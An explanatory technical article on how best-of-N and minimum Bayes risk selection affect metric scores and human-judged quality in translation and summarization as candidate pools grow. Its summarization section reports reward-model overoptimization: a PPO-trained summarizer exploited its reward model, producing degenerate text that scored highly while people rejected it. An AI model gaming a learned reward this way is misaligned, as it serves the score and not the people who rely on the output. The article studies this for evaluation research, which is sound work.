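# Metric scores and human-judged quality as the candidate pool grows in translation and summarization

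## What is measured when a candidate pool grows?

Machine translation and automatic summarization both use a model that generates text, called the generator. Given a source text, the generator assigns a probability to every possible output and builds one output token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most inputs have many acceptable outputs, and the most probable one is often not the one a reader would pick. Developers therefore often generate several candidates for the same input, score them automatically and keep the best-scoring one. The candidates form the candidate pool, N is the number of candidates, and the score used to choose between them is the selection metric.

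Adding candidates to a pool usually raises the highest metric score and cannot lower it. Finding out whether people also prefer the new top-scoring candidate requires separate human ratings.

### From one output to a pool

The cheapest way to get an output is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step:

$$y_t = \arg\max_v \; p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the source and $y_{<t}$ the tokens so far. Beam search keeps several partial outputs alive at each step instead of one (four or five is common) and returns the most probable finished one. Both are approximations to the single most probable output,

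$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; \log p(y \mid x),$$

which is out of reach because the space of outputs is too large to search. It may not be worth reaching anyway. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) recalls earlier findings that translations get worse when the beam grows large, and that the true optimum is often an empty string. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, give a German example in which an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something that everyone could see coming. Beam search returned the literal "with announcement", at a log-probability of −2.82. Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", and the generator gave their sentences about −18 each.

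Sampling draws each next token at random according to its probability, so every run can give a different output. Unrestricted sampling also produces a lot of poor text, so most researchers limit which tokens can be drawn. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value p, while epsilon sampling drops every token below a fixed probability. In the 2022 experiments, rerankers that worked on unrestricted samples mostly scored below plain beam search on automatic metrics.

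Candidates usually come from independent draws. *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compares these with a sequential pool, where the generator sees its earlier attempts and is asked for a better translation. The candidates in a sequential pool depend on one another, so a pool of size N is not quite equivalent to N independent draws.

### Best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk

Best-of-N scores each candidate separately and keeps the highest. For a pool C and a selection metric s,

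$$y_{\text{BoN}} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; s(x, y).$$

In translation the scorer is usually a quality estimation (QE) metric, which needs no human reference translation, and the procedure then goes by the name of QE reranking. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding works by agreement instead. The candidates take turns as stand-in references, and the rule keeps the one with the highest average score against them:

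$$y_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, y_j)$$

Here u is a metric that compares an output with a reference.

The two bills grow differently. As Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, set out, reranking needs a number of metric calls linear in N, and MBR a number quadratic in N. At 1,024 candidates that is 1,024 calls against just over a million. Generation costs come on top and are linear for both rules. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, put them at roughly

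$$2\theta\,(P + N \cdot T)$$

arithmetic operations for a generator with θ parameters, a prompt of P tokens and outputs of T tokens: the system processes the prompt once and pays for every candidate's text. Their scorer had half a billion parameters and their generators 3 to 72 billion, so generating cost far more than scoring. With MBR the balance can tip the other way, and one remedy is to shortlist candidates by reranking and run MBR on the shortlist.

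A small example shows how the rules diverge. The source is the German "Sie hat den Bus verpasst", the pool has four candidates, and the scores are invented. Columns A to D show each candidate's score when that column's candidate is the reference.

| Candidate | QE score | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. She missed the bus. | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.75** |
| B. She has missed the bus. | 0.82 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
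| C. She lost the bus. | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| D. The bus left without her. | **0.88** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.58 |

Best-of-N returns D. MBR returns A and ranks D last, since no other candidate in the pool resembles it. Suppose two more samples are added, both worded much like D, each scoring 0.9 against D and 0.5 against A. D's average rises to 0.68 and A's falls to 0.67, so D overtakes A. Under MBR, a new candidate can change the result by shifting the other candidates' averages, even if it isn't selected itself, whereas under best-of-N it changes the result only if it gets the highest score.

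### The selection metrics

The oldest family of metrics counts overlap with a human reference. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with a reference translation and penalises outputs that are too short. chrF does the same with characters, and ROUGE is the usual overlap score for summaries. All three need a reference, so best-of-N can use them only in experiments on texts that already have one, not in a deployed system given new input. They can also be used inside MBR, which supplies its own references.

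Learned metrics are neural networks that researchers train on human ratings. BLEURT takes the output and a reference as input, and COMET also takes the source text. MetricX is another learned metric, but its lower scores are better. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained it first on overall ratings and then mostly on error scores from professionals. It uses the same scale as those error scores, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst.

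QE metrics score a translation from the source alone, without a reference. CometKiwi, a QE metric related to COMET, is the usual choice for reranking. The main MetricX-24 entry is a hybrid, a single network that gives a reference-based score when it receives a reference and a QE score when it doesn't. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes its successor, which has hybrid, QE-only and reference-only versions.

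For summaries the counterpart is a reward model. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) had already replaced ROUGE with a score learned from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, a score that takes only the document and the summary as input. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs on comparisons instead. Labelers saw two summaries of a Reddit post and chose the better one, and the model r learned to predict that choice:

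$$P(y_0 \text{ beats } y_1) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_0) - r(x, y_1)\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A one-point lead corresponds to a predicted 73% chance of winning. Only differences between scores matter, so the team shifted the scale to give human-written reference summaries an average score of zero.

Higher is better on nearly all these scores. The exception is MetricX, where lower is better, but not every paper reports it that way. Tan and colleagues add a minus sign, so in their results −2.58 is better than −3.50.

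### The human measures

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the most detailed human measure of translation quality. Professional translators mark errors and give each a category and a severity. The weights now in common use come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021): 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. A segment with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma scores 7.1, and lower scores are better. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, which caps the score at 25.

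The spread between real systems is much narrower than that. On the 2020 English-to-German test set from WMT, the annual machine translation conference, three human translations had MQM scores between 0.75 and 1.41, and seven machine systems had scores between 2.02 and 2.99. A difference of half a point is therefore large by comparison. Some papers also flip the sign and write MQM as a negative number that improves towards zero.

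*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduces ESA, the cheaper alternative. Annotators mark error spans as major or minor without naming a category, then give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. They mark the errors first so that they have them in view when choosing the score. The score also avoids a mechanical dependence on length, whereas an uncapped error sum doubles when a flawed passage appears twice.

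*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) puts several translations of the same document on one screen and ties the scores to descriptions. A score of 65 to 80 means a good translation that needs light proofreading, and 45 to 60 means one that is usable only after substantial revision. With three translations on screen, annotation time fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds per segment. WMT (2026) now ranks automatic metrics by their correlation with these contrastive scores. ESA scores from 2024 and 2025 predate these descriptions, so using the descriptions to interpret them is somewhat imprecise.

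For summaries, the main human measure is a preference rate. Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers a generated summary next to the human-written reference and counted how often they preferred the generated one. A rate of 50 per cent means parity with the reference. The rate does not measure how strongly people prefer a summary, and it depends on how good the references are. Their main experiments used Reddit posts. On a news dataset, they found that labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the official reference summary, so beating the reference there would be weak evidence of quality.

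### Three curves against N

An experimenter can plot three different curves against pool size, and mistaking one for another causes a good deal of confusion.

The selection curve shows the average selection score of the winning candidates. It confirms that the search is working but is almost useless as evidence of quality, so Wu and colleagues grey it out in their plots.

The second-metric curve shows the same winners' scores on a different automatic metric. It is better evidence, but how much better depends on how different that metric is from the one used for selection. When the two are the same or closely related, scores are inflated, a problem researchers call metric interference. Reranking with MetricX in QE mode and then evaluating with the same network in reference mode would be an obvious case. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues use COMET as both utility and evaluator in their MBR experiments,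 though the evaluation uses human references, and they say that such gains may not carry over to other metrics. Interference can also affect public rankings. The organisers of the 2025 shared task warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR, and that the human ranking would supersede it.

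The human curve shows MQM, ESA or preference rates for the winners at each N. Write H(N) for it, with the sign turned where necessary so that up means better. The gain per added candidate between N and N + b is then

$$\frac{H(N+b) - H(N)}{b}.$$

While the selection curve is still rising, the human curve is slowing if this quantity stays positive but shrinks, has stalled if it is about zero, and has reversed if it is negative. Raw MQM rises when the human curve reverses.

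Most plots put N on a doubling scale, where even a rising straight line counts as slowing by this definition, so slowing is less dramatic than it sounds. If the step from 8 to 16 candidates and the step from 512 to 1,024 bring the same gain, each candidate added in the later step contributes 1/64 as much on average. Stalls and reversals look the same on a doubling scale as on a linear one.

Detecting any of the three requires human ratings at three or more pool sizes, which studies often can't afford. Automatic scores take little extra work to compute at many sizes. Tan and colleagues generated 1,024 candidates once for each sentence and drew smaller pools from them, but their human ratings cover only N = 1 and N = 1,024. Ratings at two sizes can show whether quality rose or fell overall, but not where the trend changed.

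### How large the pools are

| Work | Task and rule | Selection metric | Largest N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Translation, best-of-N | CometKiwi-XL | 30 |
| *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* | Translation, reranking and MBR | QE metrics; reference-based metrics for MBR | 200; 100 for MBR |
| Freitag and colleagues | Translation, MBR | BLEU, chrF, YiSi, BLEURT | 1,000 |
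| Tan and colleagues | Translation, best-of-N | CometKiwi | 1,024 |
| Garcia Gilabert and colleagues | Translation, reranking and MBR | CometKiwi; COMET for MBR | 1,024 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summarization, best-of-N | ROUGE, reward models | 2,048 |

Small rerankers work with about 8 to 30 candidates. Pools of around 128 are mid-sized, and Stiennon and colleagues used sizes from 8 to 512 to collect summaries for their labelers to compare. Researchers mostly use pools of 1,000 or more to see what happens when selection gets very strong.

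Raw N exaggerates how much stronger it gets, though. Stiennon and colleagues also measure selection by how far the distribution of winners has moved from the generator's own distribution. For best-of-N that distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

It is 2.4 at N = 30 and 6.6 at N = 2,048, so a pool 68 times larger moves the winners less than three times as far.

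## Why can a metric keep rising after quality stops?

The selection curve rises for a reason that has nothing to do with quality. Write $S_N^{\max}$ for the highest score among N candidates. One more candidate either beats that score or leaves it where it was:

$$S_{N+1}^{\max} = \max(S_N^{\max},\, S_{N+1}) \;\ge\; S_N^{\max}$$

Adding candidates to a pool cannot lower its highest metric score, so the average of these top scores over many inputs cannot fall either. This holds for any scorer. Even if the scores were random numbers, the average top score would rise as the pool grew, while the quality of the selected candidates stayed flat.

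The highest metric score rises more slowly as the pool grows. If candidates are independent draws and no two scores tie, a candidate added to a pool of N has the top score with probability 1/(N + 1). That is about 6% for the 17th candidate and 0.1% for the 1,025th. The expected gain, which is the average amount by which a new candidate beats the current best, also shrinks as the current best rises.

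### A merely noisy metric

Suppose that, across the generator's outputs for a single source, metric score and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.4. A metric that only separates easy sources from hard ones can't help choose between candidates, because every candidate in the pool shares the same source.

When score and quality are both measured in standard deviations from the generator's average, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of 0.4s. The winner's expected quality is therefore 0.4 times its expected score. The last column below gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance discussed in the previous section.

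| N | Winner's score | Winner's quality | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 1.04 | 3.86 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 1.30 | 5.93 |

The gap between score and quality widens from 1.06 at N = 16 to 1.95 at N = 1,024, yet quality never falls, though its growth slows a lot. Going from 8 to 16 candidates adds 0.14 to quality, while going from 512 to 1,024 adds 0.08, about a hundredth as much per added candidate. A better metric would raise quality at every N without changing the shape of the curve.

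Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, write the same case as a score S that equals quality Q plus independent noise Z:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[Q] + (s - \mathbb{E}[S])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the correlation is 0.4, only 0.16 of every point the winner gains in score is quality, and the rest is luck. Noise of this kind makes selection much less effective, but it can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues ran experiments with a large reward model in place of human judges, and the scores it gave eventually fell. They concluded that some other kind of error had to be involved.

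### Why doubling the pool does so little

The formula for the KL distance takes only a few steps to derive. Give every output a rank u, the share of the generator's outputs that score below it. For a random output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of N draws has a rank with density $N u^{N-1}$, which piles up near 1. The distance between the two distributions is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

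Each doubling adds just under ln 2, or 0.69, whether it costs 8 more candidates or 512.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* interprets this distance by considering a generator restricted to a subset of its outputs. The distance from the original generator is then the negative logarithm of that subset's probability. By this measure, best-of-1,024 moves the generator about as far as allowing only the top-scoring 1 in 377 outputs. The win rate under the metric levels off even sooner. The highest-scoring of N candidates outscores a new random output at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 99.2% at N = 128.

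The KL formula is only an upper bound, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves, although many papers treat it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs. The KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator can never exceed 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close when the pool rarely contains the same text twice, and short translations can easily break that condition. The literal "with announcement" translation from the previous section had a log-probability of −2.82, or about 6%. An unrestricted pool of 1,024 would contain it roughly 60 times, so for such a sentence a large N overstates how many different translations there are to choose from.

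The distance also limits how much quality selection can buy. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then no selection rule at KL distance K can raise it by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K},$$

according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. At N = 1,024 that ceiling is 3.44σ, and best-of-N with a perfect metric would reach 3.25σ, so there isn't much room for a cleverer rule at the same distance.

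Their second ceiling is more interesting, because it can produce a stall. A reward model learns from a finite number of comparisons, M, and in their setup it has no information about a response that appears in none of them. If a fraction p of all responses could answer any given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}$$

however hard anyone optimizes. Say the comparisons include up to 200 responses that would fit the prompt at hand. The two ceilings then cross at K = 5.3, or about 545 candidates. Beyond that point a larger pool no longer raises the limit on quality, though the reward model's scores can keep going up. The setup is stylized, since it gives every response an independent quality. A real reward model generalizes between similar texts and may get further on the same data. Aouad and colleagues report close fits to the predicted square-root curve, but with a 70-billion-parameter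 reward model as the judge rather than people.

### What makes quality fall

Best-of-N selects on score alone, so everything depends on what quality goes with a given score. Let g(s) be the average quality of candidates with score s. The winner's expected quality is

$$H(N) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(S_N^{\max})\big].$$

Larger pools raise the metric score of the winning candidate. If average human-judged quality rises with metric score across the whole range, the winner's expected quality also rises as the pool grows, however weak the metric. Expected quality can fall only if, over some range of high scores, higher-scoring candidates are worse on average.

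Such candidates can be very rare. Take the normal pool again, but let 1 output in 1,000 be of a faulty kind that always gets the top score and has a quality 5 standard deviations below average. The chance that the pool contains at least one is

$$p_N = 1 - 0.999^N,$$

and whenever it does, a faulty output wins. Otherwise the winner is as good as before. Writing $m_N$ for the expected top score among ordinary candidates,

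$$H(N) = (1 - p_N)\cdot 0.4\, m_N - 5\,p_N.$$

The table also includes a milder variant, where the metric overrates 1 output in 1,000 by just as much, but those outputs are of average quality.

| N | Chance of a faulty output | Quality, no faults | Quality, faults average | Quality, faults 5 below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 3.2% | 0.83 | 0.80 | **0.64** |
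| 64 | 6.2% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 128 | 12.0% | 1.04 | **0.91** | 0.31 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.13 | 0.88 | −0.25 |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | 1.30 | 0.47 | −2.74 |

With the bad faults, quality peaks at about 29 candidates, though anything from 24 to 36 gives nearly the same result. By about 200 candidates, selection does no better than taking one output at random. Quality peaks and then falls because each doubling of the pool brings a slightly smaller gain, whereas the chance of a fault nearly doubles while it is small. If the faults were ten times rarer, the peak would move to a little over 200 candidates. The peak's position therefore depends heavily on how common the faults are, and a change of generator could move it a long way even if the metric stayed the same.

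Ordinary validation of the metric would probably miss this. If the faulty outputs score 6 standard deviations above average, they lower the overall correlation from 0.40 to 0.36. A trial on 500 inputs at N = 8 would produce about four faulty winners, few enough to dismiss as bad luck.

The fall in quality is also very uneven across inputs. At N = 128, 88% of pools contain no faulty output, and their winners are better than at any smaller pool size. The other 12% lower the mean. A preference rate reflects these failures less than mean quality does, because a very bad winner counts as just one lost comparison. If judges compared each winner with a random output from the same generator and always picked the truly better one, the winners' preference rate would peak at about 71% near N = 50, a somewhat larger pool size than the one where mean quality peaks.

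These faults are invented, though a later section covers the faulty outputs that researchers have actually found in large pools.

### Heavy-tailed error

Most theoretical work on this problem studies the tails of the metric's error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one of them is enormous rather than because both are fairly large.

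*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as the sum of true quality and an independent error. It considers only outputs that score above a threshold, and lets that threshold rise. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of the remaining outputs approaches the generator's average, because almost every very high score comes from an ordinary output with an unusually large error. If the error is light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound. Best-of-N is close to this setup, since the winner usually comes from roughly the top 1/N of outputs.

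In the heavy-tailed case, quality starts and ends at average, so if selection helps at first, quality must later fall, though not below average. The milder column in the table above shows the same pattern, peaking at about 140 candidates and then sliding back towards zero. Quality can drop below that of a random output only if the errors favour bad outputs in particular. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a compatible result about the correlation between measure and goal. As the measure goes up, this correlation fades very slowly with normal error but can turn negative with power-law error.

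Quality can stop rising even when a metric's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a metric that is exact except on middling outputs, those within one standard deviation of average quality. Its errors on those outputs are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 2. A score of 7 could come from an output of quality 7, which occurs about once in a trillion draws, or from a middling output with an error of 6 or more, which occurs about once in a thousand. Middling outputs therefore come to make up most of the highest scorers. The paper gives the limiting quality as zero, but it should be 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, because the best middling outputs need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Both limits are finite, so selecting from more candidates eventually stops improving quality.

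How fast the selection curve itself rises also depends on the tail. For heavy-tailed scores the expected maximum grows in proportion to

$$(\ln N)^{1/\theta},$$

where a smaller θ means a heavier tail, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show. Normal scores correspond to θ = 2. By these growth rates, going from 16 to 1,024 candidates multiplies the expected maximum by about 1.6 when θ = 2 and by about 6 when θ = 0.5. A steep selection curve can thus be a warning sign.

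Zhang and colleagues also argue that best-of-N avoids the worst form of the problem. When rewards are heavy-tailed, a generator trained against the reward model can reach an arbitrarily high expected score at almost no KL distance from the original model, by occasionally producing an output with an extreme score. Best-of-N cannot do this because it makes no output more than N times as likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives matching limits for Rényi divergences, which penalize large probability ratios more strongly than KL does. The order-2 divergence is at most 6.2 at N = 1,024. But the guarantee covers the reward model's score, not quality, which still collapses in the worked example even though no output becomes more than N times as likely.

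The evidence so far mostly suggests that real reward models are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the Starling 7B reward model and found a roughly normal distribution, though their result for random strings of tokens was ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they raised the scores to a power to make the tails heavier. Neither group tested a translation metric, and 16,000 samples are too few to reliably detect a fault that occurs once in 100,000 outputs.

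In best-of-N selection, the shape of the score distribution matters less than whether quality falls among the top-ranked candidates. Raising scores to an odd power can change that shape greatly, but it keeps their order, so the same candidates win. A metric with a fixed range, such as MetricX (0 to 25), cannot have a heavy tail, but it can still rank a faulty translation first.

### Why MBR behaves differently

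Under MBR, each new sample serves as both a candidate and a stand-in reference. Freitag and colleagues therefore describe two benefits of a larger pool. The estimate of each candidate's expected utility becomes less noisy, and the highest-scoring candidate is chosen from more options. Best-of-N has only the second benefit. If a candidate's utility has a standard deviation of 0.2 across stand-in references, its average has a sampling error of 0.05 with 16 references and 0.006 with 1,024.

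Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Aspects of Bias and Diversity in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, split up the error of such an average. Let q be the human score of a candidate, $u_j$ its utility against stand-in reference j, and $\bar{u}$ the average over all R stand-in references:

$$(q - \bar{u})^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_j (q - u_j)^2}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_j (\bar{u} - u_j)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

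Suppose people would give a candidate 0.7, and comparing it with two stand-in references gives scores of 0.5 and 0.8. The bias term is 0.025 and the diversity term is 0.0225, so the squared error of the average is the difference, 0.0025. Misjudgments partly cancel if they go in different directions. If every reference leads to the same overestimate, the diversity term is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error. More samples can remove the sampling noise but not an error that all the comparisons share.

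MBR doesn't need as many stand-in references as candidates. Freitag and colleagues judged 1,000 English-to-German candidates against only 5 stand-in references, which cut the number of metric calls from a million to 5,000. They still found a large improvement over beam search, but measured it with BLEURT, the metric they also used for selection. The result suggests that most of the benefit of a large MBR pool comes from having more candidates to choose from, which MBR has in common with best-of-N.

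MBR adds some protection against unusual faulty outputs. In the worked example, a pool of 1,024 contains about one faulty output. If nothing else in the pool resembles it, MBR won't select it, even if a QE metric would have ranked it first. Freitag and colleagues suggest this is probably why QE reranking of the same unrestricted samples sometimes returned text unrelated to the source, while MBR had a safeguard. The protection is weaker if faulty outputs are common and resemble one another, or if the utility metric overrates a certain kind of text whichever reference it is compared with.

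They also name three pitfalls that can separate a high MBR score from a good translation:

- **Model quality.** MBR averages over the generator's samples because the distribution of human translations is unknown. If the generator is poor, its samples are poor stand-ins.
- **Validity over references.** Developers train and test utility metrics mostly with careful human references. Scores against a strange, low-probability sample may be unreliable.
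- **Validity over hypotheses.** The candidate that wins may be unlike the translations on which anyone has checked the metric, so its score may be wrong even against a good reference.

An automatic check partly addresses the first two. Freitag and colleagues ranked all 1,000 English-to-German candidates for each sentence by BLEURT against a human reference. The median rank of MBR's choice was 8, compared with 181 for the most probable translation. The samples were good substitutes for the human reference on most sentences, but for the worst 5%, MBR's choice ranked 105th or lower.

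With a weaker model of 93 million parameters instead of 375 million, MBR raised BLEURT against human references from 69.7 with beam search to 70.5, but professional translators' ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale of 0 to 6. Both had risen with the larger model. In a further test that mixed the two models' samples, BLEURT was 79.0 when the larger model supplied both the candidates and the stand-in references, 76.2 when the smaller model supplied only the stand-in references, and 73.0 when it supplied only the candidates.

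Model quality can't fully explain this, because BLEURT scores still rose when the metric used real human references. Freitag and colleagues treat the problem mainly as one of model quality, but BLEURT must also have scored the weak model's outputs inaccurately, which is the hypothesis pitfall. Best-of-N has the same pitfall, and a larger pool can make it worse under either rule by adding more unusual candidates.

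## What did human judges prefer as summary pools grew to 2,048?

One experiment on summaries comes close to directly measuring how human-judged quality changes as the candidate pool grows. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used metrics to select summaries from pools of up to 2,048 candidates, then asked people to judge the selected summaries. They meant this as a test of the metrics, since people should like the summaries that score highest on a good metric, even when the pool is large.

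The source texts were Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The team kept posts with TL;DRs of 24 to 48 tokens and used those TL;DRs as the reference summaries. The generator was a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained to imitate the TL;DRs, with no training on human preferences. For best-of-N, the team sampled at temperature 0.7, which favours likely tokens more than unrestricted sampling does.

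The team compared ROUGE, an earlier 1.3B-parameter reward model trained on roughly 47,000 human comparisons, and its final 1.3B and 6.7B reward models, trained on about 65,000. Best-of-N suits this test because it uses only the order of the candidates, so it doesn't matter that ROUGE and the reward models score in different units.

Human preference for summaries selected by ROUGE peaked at a smaller pool size, and at a substantially lower rate, than for those selected by any reward model. It also fell much faster when summaries were selected from large pools.

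The result for the reward models is less clear. The paper plots the curves with error bars of one standard error, but its text doesn't give the pool size or preference rate at any of the peaks. The written description would fit a reward-model curve that was still rising slowly at 2,048 about as well as one that had begun to fall slightly. The team also hedges, writing that ROUGE "appears to peak" sooner.

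ROUGE lost to the reward models even though it used more information. It compares each candidate with the reference summary, which labelers later saw next to the winner, whereas the reward models had only the post and the candidate. Using the reference also limits ROUGE, because a word-for-word copy of the reference would get a perfect score, but labelers could only choose at random between the two identical texts. Candidates that only resemble the reference can still beat it, so this limit applies only as candidates approach an exact copy and doesn't by itself explain a peak before 2,048.

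Some of the gain from the first few candidates only recovers quality lost to random sampling, since the team found that this kind of model writes better summaries at very low temperature than at moderate temperature. The generator also probably started well below parity with the references, since a supervised model ten times its size won just 43% of comparisons against them even at temperature zero.

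Label noise flattens all of these curves. Two labelers agreed on 72% of the comparisons used for training. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, each labeler would be wrong about 17% of the time, and a true drop in preference from 70% to 60% would appear as a drop from 63% to 57%. A peak stays at the same pool size but becomes harder to detect. Distinguishing a 3-point drop between two pool sizes from chance, at two standard errors, takes about 2,200 comparisons at each size.

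### The reversal that came from reinforcement learning

The same paper contains a much better-known reversal, and people often cite it as if it were about best-of-N. It came from training the generator. The team used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the generator write summaries and adjusts its weights to raise their reward, here defined as

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

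The first term is the reward model's score, and the second penalizes the trained model $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ for drifting away from the original supervised model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. A smaller β allows more drift. The team trained models with a range of β values and asked labelers to compare the models' summaries with the references.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With more training, people's preference for the summaries fell further below the reward model's predictions, until the predictions were anti-correlated with what people chose. The best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries, which roughly marks where quality began to decline.

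The summaries at the far end are strange. For a post by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of other posts were nearly identical except for the nouns, often including "negatively effecting" and ending in "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

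Best-of-N could not realistically have found this dialect. The model that wrote it was at a KL distance of about 250 from the supervised model, compared with 6.6 for best-of-2,048. By the formula from the previous sections, best-of-N would need around $10^{109}$ candidates to move that far. The PPO models behind the paper's main results stayed much closer, at 18 for the 1.3B version and 14 for the 6.7B version, but even those distances are well beyond the reach of any pool anyone has sampled.

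Judging by the label counts, the earlier 1.3B reward model in the best-of-N experiment is the same one used in the PPO experiment, where the team optimized against it until higher scores went with worse summaries. So the model had exploitable faults in both experiments, and how much they mattered depended on how strongly the team optimized against it.

Stiennon and colleagues report that, at the same average reward, labelers found best-of-N and PPO summaries similar in quality, but best-of-N stayed closer to the supervised model. This suggests that quality depends mostly on how much reward the summaries have gained, regardless of the method. If so, a pool big enough to reach the rewards of the over-trained models might also produce poor summaries. But the comparison can only cover rewards that best-of-N actually reaches, and the paper doesn't show the data behind it.

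### How often the metrics agree with people

The team also measured how often each metric picks the same summary as a labeler when both summaries come from the same model at the same temperature. This agreement rate is the right measure for best-of-N, which only compares candidates from one generator. The last column shows the agreement rate from always choosing the longer summary.

| Source of both summaries | Another labeler | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Length |
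|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised, Reddit | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B supervised, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B human-feedback, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B supervised, news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

The first row matches the pools in the best-of-N experiment. If scores and a labeler's opinions follow the joint normal distribution used in the previous section, an agreement rate can be turned into a correlation ρ:

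$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

ROUGE's 57.7% then corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, and the 6.7B reward model's 70.8% to 0.61. At those correlations, the reward model's pick from 8 candidates would be slightly better than ROUGE's pick from 2,048. This explains well why ROUGE's curve is so much lower, but it can't explain why the curve turns down, because noise alone never makes quality fall as the pool grows.

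The third row, which covers the human-feedback model, comes closer to an explanation. That model was trained with PPO against the 6.7B reward model, and labelers generally preferred its summaries to the references. On pairs of these better summaries, ROUGE predicted labelers' preferences no better than chance. Some of the loss comes from harder pairs, since labelers also agreed less with one another, but the 6.7B reward model stayed above chance. If a metric stops working once the summaries are good, human-judged quality would level off as the pool grows. Whether quality would then fall depends on how people judge the candidates ROUGE ranks highest in a large pool, and the published rates come only from ordinary samples.

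ROUGE is largely insensitive to sentence order, and a summary earns no ROUGE credit for a good point that the Reddit user left out of the TL;DR. At temperature zero, the human-feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones, although people preferred the human-feedback models' summaries.

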